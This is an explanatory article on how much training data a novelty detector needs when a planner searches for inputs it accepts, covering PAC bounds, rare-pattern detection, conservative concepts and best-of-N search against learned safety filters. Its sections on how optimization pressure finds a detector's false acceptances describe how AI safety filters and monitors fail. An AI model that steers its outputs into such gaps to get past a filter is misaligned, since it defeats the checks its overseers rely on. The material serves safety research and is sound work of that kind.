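# How much data a novelty detector needs when a planner searches for inputs it accepts

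## What is a novelty detector, and what changes when a planner searches for inputs it accepts?

A novelty detector is a rule that learns mainly from examples of normal inputs, accepts new inputs that resemble them and rejects the rest. Banks use such rules to check card payments, and websites use them to check login attempts. *A review of novelty detection* (2014) reports that abnormal examples are usually too scarce to learn from, while normal ones are plentiful. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues add in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) that abnormal inputs are too varied for any collection of them to be complete.

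Learning theory has well-developed results on how many examples a novelty detector needs when the inputs it will face arise independently of the detector. Those results change when an optimizer picks the inputs. For instance, an AI system choosing among plans may look for the one that scores best on its objective among all those a detector accepts. Here, a planner is any optimizer that searches this way, whether or not anyone built it to fool the detector. If the detector wrongly accepts an input that scores well, the planner will tend to find it.

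### Two errors, and how to count them

For example, a temperature sensor on a water pump reads between 41 and 63 degrees over a month of healthy running, and an engineer sets up a detector that accepts any reading in that range. If the pump later runs at a harmless 64 degrees and sets off the alarm, the detector has made a false rejection, which means it has rejected a normal input. A false acceptance is the opposite mistake, where the detector accepts an input it should have rejected.

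Some false acceptances occur because the input lacks the information needed to tell normal from abnormal, and more data of the same kind won't prevent them. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) examines rain gauges in Oklahoma and sub-Saharan Africa. When dust blocks a gauge, it reports zero rainfall, which is also the most common correct reading in most places on Earth. A detector that sees only the gauge's own reading has to accept zero, however many years of records it learns from. The study's methods add the missing information by comparing each gauge with its neighbours.

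The names of the two errors vary. The rain-gauge engineers call a false acceptance a missed alarm, while Ruff and colleagues, following statistical usage, call it a type II error. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call it a false positive because they treat normal inputs as the positive class. Their survey also explains how the names for the field differ. Novelty detection, anomaly detection and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection differ in details, such as whether the system must also classify the normal inputs, but an OOD detector is essentially the deep-learning version of a novelty detector.

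The false rejection rate is easier to measure than the false acceptance rate. Engineers have normal examples, so they can set the threshold to reject, say, 1% of them, which fixes the false rejection rate. Measuring the false acceptance rate also requires a distribution over candidate inputs, called the reference distribution, and nobody knows the true one for abnormal inputs. Ruff and colleagues note that several standard methods implicitly assume that abnormal inputs are spread uniformly over the whole input space. This assumption is reasonable for accidental faults, but it poorly describes inputs that a planner chooses. Some methods also train on outlier data, which are examples of abnormal inputs, such as stock photographs used in place of whatever a camera should not see. Ruff and colleagues caution that these examples may not represent the abnormal inputs that arrive later.

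### Sample complexity in the passive setting

In the passive setting, test inputs come from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the detector. The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of training examples needed to reach a stated error with a stated confidence. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, explain that the definition must allow a small error because a finite sample always misses some fine detail. It must also allow a small chance of a larger error because the sample may be unrepresentative, as when the month of pump readings coincides with a cold spell.

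How much data the detector needs depends partly on whether the problem is realizable, meaning that the true rule belongs to the class from which the learner chooses. The engineer chose among intervals, so the problem is realizable if the healthy temperatures form an interval and the records are clean. The tightest interval around the data then lies inside the true one, so the detector makes false rejections near the edges but no false acceptances. Now suppose that the pump also has a healthy idle state near 20 degrees, and that a reading of 30 means trouble. No single interval is correct any more, because any interval wide enough to cover both healthy states also accepts 30.

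The other idea is the VC dimension, which measures how rich a class of rules is by the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Intervals can label two temperatures, 50 and 60, in all four ways, because one interval contains both, another only 50, another only 60, and another neither. They cannot do the same with three temperatures, because any interval that contains 50 and 70 also contains 60. Intervals therefore have VC dimension 2. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, which the engineer might use after adding a pressure gauge, have VC dimension 4. In these cases the dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a family of sine-based rules with a single parameter and infinite VC dimension.

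### The conservative concept boundary

The same problem arises in AI safety when people try to teach a machine a concept that it will then act on. In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher in the field, proposed learning a rule that is simple and admits as few instances as possible.

In his example, 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits and is simple, but it also admits −1 and 9 to the power 999, which resemble the examples only in being odd. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and admits only nine numbers. "Prime numbers between 3 and 19" is slightly more complicated but admits only seven. A list of the four examples admits the fewest, but it is not simple and does not generalize.

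In the burrito problem, a planner searches for a way to make something that fits a learned concept. An AI system that has seen five burritos and five other things must make a burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest rule that separates the two groups will probably not mention poison, because the examples do not require it to. Adding a burrito laced with botulinum toxin as a negative example may teach the system to avoid botulinum but not ricin, and adding one with ricin may not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. Yudkowsky hoped that a conservative rule would rely instead on the positive examples, which happen not to be poisonous, and exclude anything that differs from them in an unfamiliar way. The rule must still accept a sixth burrito that is not a molecular copy of the first five. He wanted the rule to apply to actual burritos rather than images of them, since a poisoned burrito can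 look the same in a photograph as a safe one. He also wanted the system to be similarly conservative in the steps it takes to make the burrito.

Taylor et al. (2016) illustrate the same requirement with screwdrivers. A system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects should produce an ordinary screwdriver, even though a tiny one might be cheaper to make and still fit the simplest description. They argue that an ordinary classifier is a poor tool for this because its negative examples have to represent the negatives it will meet in use. Once a system optimizes for acceptance, the negatives that matter are strange edge cases that training sets seldom include. They suggest that good anomaly detection would help, but acknowledge that nobody has yet defined exactly what makes a concept reasonably conservative.

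Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, describes the problem geometrically. A two-class classifier divides the whole input space between its classes, so it labels a vast region far from any example as "burrito". Turner proposes penalizing a classifier for the share of the input space it assigns to known classes, in addition to the usual penalties for errors and complexity. One can compute this share exactly for a decision tree, but it is hard even to estimate for a neural network that takes images as input, because sampling random images reveals almost nothing about where the accepted region ends.

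A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's article asked whether a novelty detector is more than a classifier with a heavy penalty on false acceptances. The reply was that every classifier is meant to avoid false positives, and that the difficulty is training data that are ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. A heavier penalty affects only mistakes that show up in training, so a penalty on accepting poisoned burritos has no effect if the data contain none.

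Christiano (2016), replying to Yudkowsky, raised a more basic objection. If we could actually run some process to judge whether a thing is a good burrito, a learner rewarded by that judge would do well to stick to definite burritos. It would then learn the cautious concept without anyone having to engineer conservatism. Yudkowsky doubted that such a judge could be built, since it would have to catch poisons that its makers did not know about. Christiano thought the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the producer, and noted that a judge that checks 1% of burritos can use fifty times the producer's resources on each. Without a reliable judge to supply the missing negative examples, the boundary has to come from the examples at hand, so their number matters a great deal.

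Yudkowsky did not present conservatism as a complete answer. He warned that even a simple and conservative concept might "still include some dangerous instances" if a strong enough optimizer searched everything inside its boundary for the instance most extreme by some other criterion.

### Three guarantees

That warning turns on a distinction that is easy to lose in the phrase "with high probability". Someone who says that a detector is reliable might mean any of these:

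- (a) Reliable on average: with high probability, the detector judges a random test input correctly.
- (b) Reliable everywhere: with high probability over the training data, the detector judges every input correctly.
- (c) Reliable under choice: with high probability over the training data, the detector judges correctly whatever input a planner picks after the detector is known.

In the pump example, the engineer might instead use a more flexible detector that can accept several separate ranges. It correctly accepts 41 to 63 degrees, but because of one corrupted training record, it also accepts a range one ten-thousandth of a degree wide around 90 degrees, where the pump is close to failure. The detector is still very reliable on average. If the reference distribution is uniform from 0 to 100 degrees, a random reading has a one-in-a-million chance of landing in that narrow range, and an auditor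 who tries 10,000 random readings has about a 1% chance of finding it.

Now suppose a controller sets the temperature and may use any setting the detector accepts. The pump moves more water the hotter it runs, so the best accepted setting is in the sliver. A controller that can read the detector's rule will choose that setting immediately, which raises the chance of a false acceptance from one in a million to one. This happens even though the controller's objective doesn't reward fooling the detector, because the objective rises with temperature and the detector's mistake is at the hot end.

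If the detector judges every input correctly, there is no wrongly accepted input for any planner to return, so (b) implies (c) with the same confidence. Conversely, if even one wrongly accepted input exists, a planner whose objective peaks there will return it. Against planners with unlimited search and arbitrary objectives, (b) and (c) are therefore equivalent. For safety alone, it is enough that the detector never wrongly accepts an input. But a detector that rejects everything meets that condition and is useless, so the requirement must also limit false rejections.

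Readers can also confuse a high probability of being right about each input with a high probability of being right about all inputs at once. Suppose that the corrupted record falls at a different random place each time the engineer trains a detector. Every detector still has a sliver somewhere, even though the chance that it covers any particular abnormal temperature named beforehand is about one in a million.

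Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, make this distinction for a different kind of accept-or-reject rule, the Bloom filter, which is a compact record of a set that always accepts members and occasionally accepts outsiders. The usual analysis fixes the queries, then calculates the probability that a randomly constructed filter fails on them. Naor and Yogev instead fix the filter first and let an adversary choose each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones. In their example, a mail server uses a Bloom filter as a white list of senders. Spammers can write to their own accounts, see which sender addresses get through, and use the results to collect far more usable addresses than the few they tested. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, study the corresponding case for learned rules, where an adversary with unlimited computing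 power can see how the learner works and choose any test inputs.

Most real planners fall between a random draw and an unlimited search. Search pressure is how far a planner's choice departs from a random draw. We can measure it by the number of candidates tried, or by a density ratio, which compares how often the planner proposes an input with how often that input occurs under the reference distribution. In work on attacks, the usual measure is a perturbation budget, which limits how far an adversary may move a given input, for example by capping the change to any pixel. The robust error is the chance that a random input has some allowed perturbation on which the learned rule is wrong. With a budget of zero, this is the ordinary error rate.

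Slivers like the pump's do arise in practice. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. This is a two-class problem rather than novelty detection, but the true answer is known for every point on either sphere, which is rare. After 50 million training points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. But they did find errors when they started from random points and moved along the sphere in whichever direction made the network's answer worse. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from a random point, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

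They repeated the experiment with a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, so they could tell from its 500 coefficients whether any error existed. The problem is realizable because some ellipsoids separate the spheres perfectly. When the network was trained on a million points, it again made no errors on 20 million random tests, but 325 of the coefficients were outside the permitted range, and each of those guarantees an error somewhere. When it was trained on 50 million points, all its coefficients were within range, so a search could not find any errors.

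## How many samples does a detector need when nobody is searching?

The simplest case is a finished detector that only needs testing. Suppose an engineer tries it on n fresh normal examples and it accepts them all. If its false rejection rate were really ε or more, the chance of such a clean run would be at most (1 − ε)^n. Once that chance falls to δ, the engineer can certify a rate below ε with confidence 1 − δ. This takes

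n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε))

examples. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the right-hand side is 58.4, so 59 examples are enough. Neither the number of input features nor the complexity of the detector appears in the formula.

*PAC-Wrap* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2022) applies this count to both kinds of error. It takes any detector that gives each input an anomaly score, and uses labelled examples to choose the score above which the detector should reject. Placing the threshold at the highest score among 59 normal examples keeps the false rejection rate below 5%, with 95% confidence. Another 59 labelled abnormal examples can limit the false acceptance rate in the same way. With 93 examples, one may fall on the wrong side of the threshold and the same guarantee still holds. Some of the experiments on machine telemetry had only 30 to 40 labelled anomalies, so they used a weaker guarantee of 10% error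 with 90% confidence, which takes 22 examples.

The confidence level matters in practice. Standard conformal prediction, a common way to set such thresholds, controls the error rate only on average across possible calibration samples. In Li and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits with a 5% target, the conformal thresholds missed the target in nearly half of the trials, while their own thresholds missed it in fewer than 5%.

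A small sample can be enough to certify a threshold, but certification doesn't improve a poor detector. On a set of celebrity photographs in which bald people were the anomalies, the scores of normal and anomalous photographs overlapped so much that no single threshold kept both error rates below 5%. Li and colleagues had to relax the limit to 15%, and on two other datasets to 25% and 35%.

The guarantee also covers only average reliability on future anomalies from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and a very low error rate takes many examples to certify. At 95% confidence, certifying an error rate below ε takes roughly 3/ε examples, or 2,995 for a rate below one in a thousand. An auditor would need about three million random readings to have a 95% chance of hitting the one-in-a-million sliver in the pump detector.

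### Rare patterns

Testing a detection rule takes few samples because the rule is fixed before the test data arrive. A learner that uses the data to choose its rule needs more samples, and without any assumptions, no number is enough. *A Radon-Nikodým Perspective on Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that the no-free-lunch theorem suggests anomaly detection is impossible if the normal and abnormal distributions can be anything. Every positive result therefore restricts the problem in some way.

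*Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2016) restricts it by fixing a set H of patterns in advance. A pattern is a yes-or-no property of an input, such as "the temperature is between 60 and 70 degrees". The detector rejects any input with a pattern from H that is rare in the data.

To define "rarely", let P(h) be the probability that an input from the data source has pattern h. The source may include a few anomalies, as long as most of what it produces is normal. A narrow band of temperatures will contain fewer readings than a wide one simply because it is narrow, so comparing P(h) across patterns would be unfair. Siddiqui and colleagues divide by U(h), the probability that an input from a reference distribution has the pattern. The reference distribution is usually uniform. The normalized probability is

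f(h) = P(h) / U(h),

and a pattern is τ-rare if f(h) ≤ τ. With τ = 0.1, for example, a pattern is rare if it turns up at most a tenth as often as it would by chance. An input is a τ-outlier if it has at least one τ-rare pattern.

A detector with a finite sample cannot distinguish a pattern exactly at τ from one just above it, so the definition includes a tolerance, again written ε. The detector must reject every τ-outlier and accept every input whose patterns all have f(h) above τ + ε. It may accept or reject the inputs in between.

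The algorithm is short:

1. Draw N training examples.
2. For each pattern, estimate f(h) by the fraction of examples that have it, divided by U(h).
3. Reject an input if any of its patterns has an estimate of at most τ + ε/2.

Finding a rare pattern among very many can take a lot of computing, but the analysis counts only the data required.

The proof starts with a single pattern h. By Hoeffding's inequality, the pattern's observed frequency differs from its true probability by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nt²). The estimate of f(h) is wrong by more than ε/2 exactly when the observed frequency is wrong by more than ε·U(h)/2. Substituting that for t gives a probability of at most 2·exp(−N·ε²·U(h)²/2).

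The union bound then covers all the patterns together, because the chance that at least one estimate is bad is no more than the sum of the separate chances. If U_min is the smallest U(h) in the set, that sum is at most 2|H|·exp(−N·ε²·U_min²/2), and it falls to δ or below when

N ≥ (2 / (ε²·U_min²)) · ln(2|H|/δ).

When every estimate is within ε/2 of the true value, every τ-rare pattern has an estimate of at most τ + ε/2, so the detector rejects every τ-outlier. Any pattern with f(h) above τ + ε has an estimate above τ + ε/2, so the detector accepts an input if all its patterns are like this.

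For the pump, let the patterns be the ten 10-degree bands from 0 to 100 degrees, with a uniform reference distribution. Then |H| = 10 and U_min = 0.1. With τ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires 5,000 × ln(400), or about 30,000, independent readings. The detector then rejects any band that holds 2% of the readings or fewer. The single corrupted record at 90 degrees, which made the flexible detector accept a narrow range around it, has no effect here because one reading in 30,000 is far below 2%.

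If the set of patterns is infinite, the VC dimension V takes the place of the logarithm of its size:

N ≥ (256 / (ε²·U_min²)) · (V·ln(256/(ε²·U_min²)) + ln(8/δ)).

For all temperature intervals at least 10 degrees wide, V is 2 and the same settings give about 20 million readings. Most of the increase comes from loose constants in the proof, so the formula is more useful for showing how the requirement grows than for estimating its size. Siddiqui and colleagues work out V for the patterns that several existing detectors use implicitly. In d dimensions, V is d + 1 for half-spaces, 2d for rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, and at most (d² + 3d)/2 for ellipsoids. With 50 features, these values are 51, 100 and at most 1,325.

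This guarantee is stronger than the one from 59 clean trials. With probability 1 − δ over the training data, the detector is right about all τ-outliers and all sufficiently common inputs at once, so it is reliable everywhere in the sense of the previous section. A planner can then inspect the finished detector and search indefinitely without finding a τ-outlier that the detector accepts. The number of samples needed stays finite because the union bound is over patterns rather than inputs. In the pump example, once the ten estimates are right, they determine the verdict for each of the infinitely many temperatures.

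### How quickly the detectors learned

Siddiqui and colleagues tested how much data such detectors need in practice by training them on samples of 16 to 32,768 examples from three benchmarks: Covertype (10 features), Particle (50) and Shuttle (9). The patterns came from Isolation Forest, a detector that splits the data with random decision trees, so each pattern was a rectangle defined by at most k threshold tests. They varied k from 1 to 10, repeated each run 50 times, and measured how often the detector ranked a random anomaly as stranger than a random normal input.

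On every benchmark, all the curves came close to their final level by around 1,024 examples. Particle has five times as many features as the others but did not converge noticeably more slowly. Simple patterns tended to converge faster than complex ones, as the theory predicts, though the difference was small. Scoring each input by its rarest pattern did about as well as or better than Isolation Forest's own score on Covertype and Shuttle, and slightly worse on Particle.

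A thousand examples is far fewer than the bounds require, but the experiment also tested an easier requirement. A ranking score averages over the anomalies in the benchmark, so it would barely change if the detector wrongly accepted a small region containing none of them. The curves are good evidence that detectors become reliable on average with few examples, but they don't show that a thousand examples make every pattern estimate accurate, as the theorem requires.

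### Small patterns and harmful ones

The factor 1/U_min² can dominate the bound, but it is easy to overlook because Siddiqui and colleagues leave it out when they summarize their result in terms of ε, δ and the complexity of the patterns. If the engineer divides the pump's range into 100 bands of one degree each, the logarithm rises only from 6.0 to 8.3, but 1/U_min² increases a hundredfold, so the bound grows from 30,000 readings to 4.1 million. With bands as narrow as the sliver, one ten-thousandth of a degree, the bound exceeds 10^14.

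The same thing happens when patterns combine many features. Suppose each input has 20 yes-or-no attributes and a pattern can require any subset of them. There are about a million such patterns, which adds little to the logarithm. But under a uniform reference distribution, the probability that an input has all 20 attributes is about one in a million, so 1/U_min² is about 10^12. If patterns can require at most three attributes, 1/U_min² falls to 64.

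The requirement is this large partly because the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for how little the observed frequency of a rare event varies. Chernoff and Bernstein bounds do, and they replace 1/U_min² with a multiple of 1/U_min. For the hundred one-degree bands, this reduces the requirement from 4.1 million readings to about 46,000. The number of readings must still grow as U_min shrinks. If a band should contain one reading in a million, finding it empty is informative only after the engineer has collected on the order of a million readings.

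Wide patterns need fewer samples, but they are less precise. If the healthy readings are spread evenly between 41 and 63 degrees, about 14% of them fall in the band from 60 to 70. The ten-band detector therefore accepts the whole band, including 69 degrees, which the healthy pump never reached. A controller designed to run the pump as hot as possible will choose a setting just under 70. If the bearings begin to fail at 68, the pump breaks, even though every estimate was accurate and the theorem held. One-degree bands would have stopped the controller at about 63.

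Better estimates don't help when the patterns are wrong. On Covertype, rectangles defined by a single test performed better than those defined by ten, and the gap did not appear to come from a shortage of data. In supervised learning, a richer class of patterns normally does at least as well as a simpler one once there are enough examples. On Shuttle, a variant that averaged the pattern frequencies got steadily worse as the training set grew. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute both results to a mismatch between statistical rarity and whatever made the benchmark's anomalies anomalous. With small samples, noise in the Shuttle data happened to push the scores toward the right answer, and more data removed that noise.

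For ordinary anomalies, this mismatch lowers the detection rate by an amount engineers can measure on a benchmark. The loss can be far larger with a planner, because the planner may settle on a harmful input whose patterns are all common. A poisoned burrito is one example, if the patterns describe only size, shape and weight. The theorem rules out accepted outliers, so it protects against harmful inputs only to the extent that they have rare patterns.

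### Estimating the whole density

A more ambitious approach is to estimate the probability density at every point, instead of using a fixed list of patterns, and reject inputs where the density is low. The usual method, kernel density estimation, places a small bump on each training example and adds the bumps together.

Increasing the width b of the bumps blurs the true density more but gives each point more neighbours to average over. For a smooth density in d dimensions, the squared error from blurring grows as b⁴, and the squared error from having few neighbours is proportional to 1/(N·b^d). The total squared error is smallest when b shrinks as N^(−1/(4+d)), and it then falls as N^(−4/(4+d)). Siddiqui and colleagues cite this rate as the reason to work with patterns instead.

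| Number of features | Squared error falls as | Extra data to halve it | Extra data to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | N^(−0.67) | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 10 | N^(−0.29) | 11 times | 3,200 times |
| 50 | N^(−0.07) | 12,000 times | 3 × 10^13 times |

If a thousand examples gave a tolerable estimate with 50 features, reducing the total squared error tenfold would take about 3 × 10^16. Because this error is added up over the whole space, the estimated density could still be badly wrong in a small region. Siddiqui and colleagues also point out that a density need not be smooth. It can be high at one point and close to zero all around it, which makes a nearby example poor evidence of the density at a given point.

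For some versions of the problem, finding the region of high density directly saves no samples over estimating the density first. *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* (2026) studies sets that should contain the most probable outcomes given some measured conditions. It proves lower bounds on their error that match, up to logarithmic factors, the rates for estimating a conditional density and a regression function. The bounds apply to sets of any shape and to all procedures except those whose sets are much too large. So the savings from patterns come from asking a coarser question that can be answered from a limited list of frequencies.

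### Minimum-volume sets and one-class support vector machines

Another coarser question is which region to accept from a limited family. In *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, Scott and Nowak (2006) look for the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the normal data, such as 95%. They measure size with a known reference measure, usually ordinary volume. The learner returns the smallest candidate region that contains nearly 95% of the training examples.

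*Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (2025) describes this task as classification between the data and uniform noise, and the bounds do resemble those for classification. For a finite family G, Scott and Nowak's result implies that

n ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2|G|/δ)

examples are enough for two things to hold together with probability 1 − δ. The region contains the target share of normal inputs to within 2ε, and its volume is no greater than that of the best region in the family. There are 5,050 intervals with whole-degree endpoints between 0 and 100. For these, coming within 5 percentage points of the target with 95% confidence takes about 39,000 readings. A family of finite VC dimension has a similar bound with larger constants.

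The formula has no U_min because the learner calculates volumes exactly and only has to estimate how much of the normal data each region contains. If abnormal inputs are uniformly distributed, the region's share of the total volume is also its false acceptance rate. Scott and Nowak therefore bound both error rates, but only on average, using the reference measure as the distribution of abnormal inputs. Their theorem doesn't limit which abnormal inputs the region accepts or how far they lie from the normal ones. Limiting that distance requires a boundary estimate that is accurate everywhere, as measured by Hausdorff distance.

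The best region in the family can also be a weak standard of comparison. If the pump spends about half its time in its healthy idle state, even the best interval holding 95% of the readings accepts 30 degrees. A richer family would include a better region, but it would also have a larger |G| or VC dimension. A minimum-volume set can also extend past the true boundary of the normal region, whereas the smallest rectangle enclosing the data stays inside that region if the region is a rectangle.

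The one-class support vector machine, a standard novelty detector since around 2000, has a narrower aim. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues look for a simple region that a new normal input falls outside with probability at most ν, a number the user sets beforehand. They describe the region with a function built from a small subset of the training examples and keep the function simple by limiting the length of a weight vector.

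This requirement covers only false rejections, and only on average. A detector that accepted every input would satisfy it perfectly. The method avoids this by preferring a small region, but it sets no numerical limit on false acceptances. Siddiqui and colleagues cite benchmark studies in which detectors based on rare patterns did significantly better than one-class support vector machines.

### Learning about anomalies from unlabelled data

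In most safety applications, false acceptances matter more, and bounding them on real anomalies requires some information about what the anomalies look like. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) get this information from unlabelled data in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*. Their example is a survey of freshwater insects. Biologists have a clean collection of only the species they know, plus a fresh, unlabelled sample in which a share α of the insects belong to other species, called aliens in the paper.

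Any existing novelty detector can give each insect an anomaly score. For a given score x, let F_0(x) be the fraction of known insects that score x or below, F_m(x) the fraction of the mixed sample, and F_a(x) the fraction of aliens. The mixed sample contains the other two groups in known proportions, so

F_a(x) = (F_m(x) − (1 − α)·F_0(x)) / α.

Suppose 10% of the mixed sample are aliens, and 87% of the mixed sample and 96% of the clean sample score below some threshold. Then (0.87 − 0.9 × 0.96)/0.1 = 0.06, so the detector would miss an estimated 6% of the aliens. A higher threshold means fewer false rejections, so the algorithm uses the highest threshold that keeps this estimate below the permitted miss rate q.

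Dividing by α magnifies sampling errors. If the 87% should have been 87.5%, the estimated miss rate would jump from 6% to 11%. To keep the error below ε at every threshold at once, Liu and colleagues need n examples in each of the two samples, where

n > ½ · ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)².

The detector then catches at least 1 − q − ε of the aliens with probability 1 − δ. With ε and δ both at 0.05, this guarantee requires about 315,000 examples in each sample if there are 10% aliens, and about 35 million if there are 1%. The quality of the underlying detector doesn't affect the guarantee, but a poor detector will reject many known insects to meet it.

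Klüttermann and Müller (2025), in *Rare anomalies require large datasets*, found the same inverse-square growth in an easier task, detecting whether an unlabelled dataset contains any anomalies. In more than three million statistical tests on simulated data, five detectors needed about c/α² examples for an even chance of success, where α is the fraction of examples that are anomalies and c ranged from about 2 for the best detector to 30 for the worst. Even with an optimistic c of 1, a detector would need 10,000 examples when 1% are anomalies and a million when 0.1% are. The number grows with the inverse square of α because a sample of n examples contains about αn anomalies, which have to stand out against random variation that grows as √n.

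The guarantee for open category detection also assumes that the biologists know α or an upper bound on it. An upper bound is enough if aliens tend to score at least as high as known species, but overestimating α can cause many more false rejections. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the study, tested overestimates of up to one percentage point on six datasets. The detection rate rose by less than 5 points, while the false rejection rate rose by as much as 25 points.

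The bound on α generally has to come from outside the data. Any mixture that contains 10% aliens is equally consistent with 20% aliens, half of which look exactly like known species. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that, under mild conditions on the clean distribution, no method can extract a useful upper bound from the two samples without further assumptions. They tested several ways to estimate α that worked reasonably well on most of the larger datasets, but none has a finite-sample guarantee.

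In simulations, the algorithm usually reached its target with far fewer examples than the theorem requires. It tended to miss it when α and n were both small. On the six real datasets, the false rejection rate ranged from 0.06% to 85%, depending mainly on how well the detector separated the two groups.

The guarantee still holds if the share of aliens changes after training, as when a river brings in more of the same unfamiliar species, but the distribution the aliens come from must stay the same. A new species that happens to score low can get past the threshold every time. This risk is modest in the insect survey, since the insects' features don't change in response to the detector. Liu and colleagues write that a guarantee of this kind "does not make sense" in adversarial settings, because there is no fixed distribution of aliens over which to define the detection rate.

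## How does the requirement grow with the amount of search?

When a planner's search is limited, we can still define an error rate over a distribution of inputs. In the simplest case, the planner draws N candidates independently from a reference distribution, discards those the detector rejects, and returns the remaining candidate that scores best on its objective.

### Blind search

Suppose the detector falsely accepts a share ε of the reference distribution. One candidate misses that share with probability 1 − ε, and all N miss it with probability (1 − ε)^N. The chance that the candidates include at least one false acceptance is therefore

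1 − (1 − ε)^N.

With ε = 10⁻⁴, a single draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a false acceptance. The chance of at least one false acceptance rises to about 9.5% with 1,000 draws and 99.995% with 100,000.

Holding the risk to 5% at N = 100,000 requires ε to be about 5 × 10⁻⁷. The engineer can certify this with clean trials, but the trials must now be candidates from the reference distribution, each labelled by someone who can tell whether the detector should have rejected it. At 95% confidence, it takes about 5.8 million of them without a single false acceptance. The same ratio holds at any scale. The planner's risk is 5% when (1 − ε)^N = 0.95, and n clean trials are convincing when (1 − ε)^n = 0.05, so

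n / N = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4.

The engineer needs about 58 labelled test candidates for every candidate the planner may try. Only the accepted ones need close inspection, because a rejected candidate can't be a false acceptance. If the detector accepts 1% of the reference distribution, an expert has to examine about 58,000 accepted candidates.

Certification assumes that the detector's error rate is already low enough. If some rule in the class makes no errors (the realizable case), the standard bounds on the number of labelled candidates needed to learn such a detector are roughly proportional to 1/ε, and therefore to N. Otherwise the number needed grows as 1/ε², and therefore as N², and even the best rule in the class may have too high an error rate.

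The formula gives the chance that a false acceptance is among the candidates, but whether the planner returns it depends on its score. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse a language model that generates N responses, drops those a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the one with the highest learned reward. In their simplest example there are only two possible responses, and the unsafe one passes the filter and scores higher, so the risk is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^N. With more possible responses, the risk depends on whether the unsafe ones that pass the filter score higher than the safe ones. If 1% of draws are unsafe responses that pass the filter and outscore every safe one, the chance of returning an unsafe response is at least 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

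Search can also reduce the risk. If the pump detector's sliver lay at 10 degrees instead of 90, a controller that ranks hotter settings higher would not select it whenever its candidates included a reading between 41 and 63. An engineer who doesn't know the objective can't rely on this. In language-model experiments, Wachi and colleagues found that the risk grew with N mainly because the unsafe responses that passed the filter became more likely to outrank every safe one.

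### Choosing a reference distribution

Changing the reference distribution changes ε without changing the detector. The sliver around 90 degrees covers one millionth of a uniform distribution from 0 to 100. If the controller proposes only settings between 85 and 95, the sliver covers one part in 100,000 of that range, and a thousand candidates include a setting in it about 1% of the time instead of 0.1%. The engineer can't use the month of healthy readings to choose between these figures, because it contains nothing above 63 degrees. Positive examples alone don't determine the reference distribution, and another 5.8 million of them would not guarantee anything about false acceptances.

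One might learn a reference distribution from the positive examples and require the planner to stay close to it. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that this distribution can pick up accidental traits. If the examples are burritos that all have the same level of radioactivity, the distribution may rule out ordinary burritos with a slightly different level. It could still allow burritos containing nanomachines, because some of the examples contained metal and others didn't.

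In one common setting, a language model generates the candidates, so the reference distribution is known and a novelty detector can train on more responses from the same model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) takes this approach, training a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's predictions are worse on unusual responses, so the prediction error is subtracted from the reward. On grade-school mathematics problems, picking the response with the highest reward gave a peak accuracy of 79.3%, which fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was 81.1% at 512.

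The penalty helped less on BigBench-Hard, whose reasoning tasks are very different from the mathematics problems used to train the detector. Accuracy fell from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty, and from 17.3% to 1.7% without it. These results are encouraging for a search of a few hundred candidates from a familiar source, but they measure average accuracy and don't bound how often rare false acceptances occur.

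### Density ratios

Counting candidates works only for planners that draw them independently. The density ratio is more general. Let P(x) be the probability of input x under the reference distribution and Q(x) the probability that the planner returns it. Suppose that for every x,

Q(x) ≤ 2^b · P(x).

Summing this over all falsely accepted inputs shows that the planner returns one of them with probability at most 2^b · ε. The bound holds even if the planner has access to the detector's rule, as long as its choices still respect the cap. A planner that can identify the falsely accepted inputs can reach the bound by raising their probability as much as the cap allows.

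The number of samples needed therefore grows roughly as 2^b. Keeping the risk at 5% requires ε to be at most 0.05/2^b, and certifying that with 95% confidence takes about 60 × 2^b clean trials. That is 61,000 trials at 10 bits and 63 million at 20 bits. For some simple classes of rules, the data requirement also grows exponentially with the number of input bits an adversary may flip.

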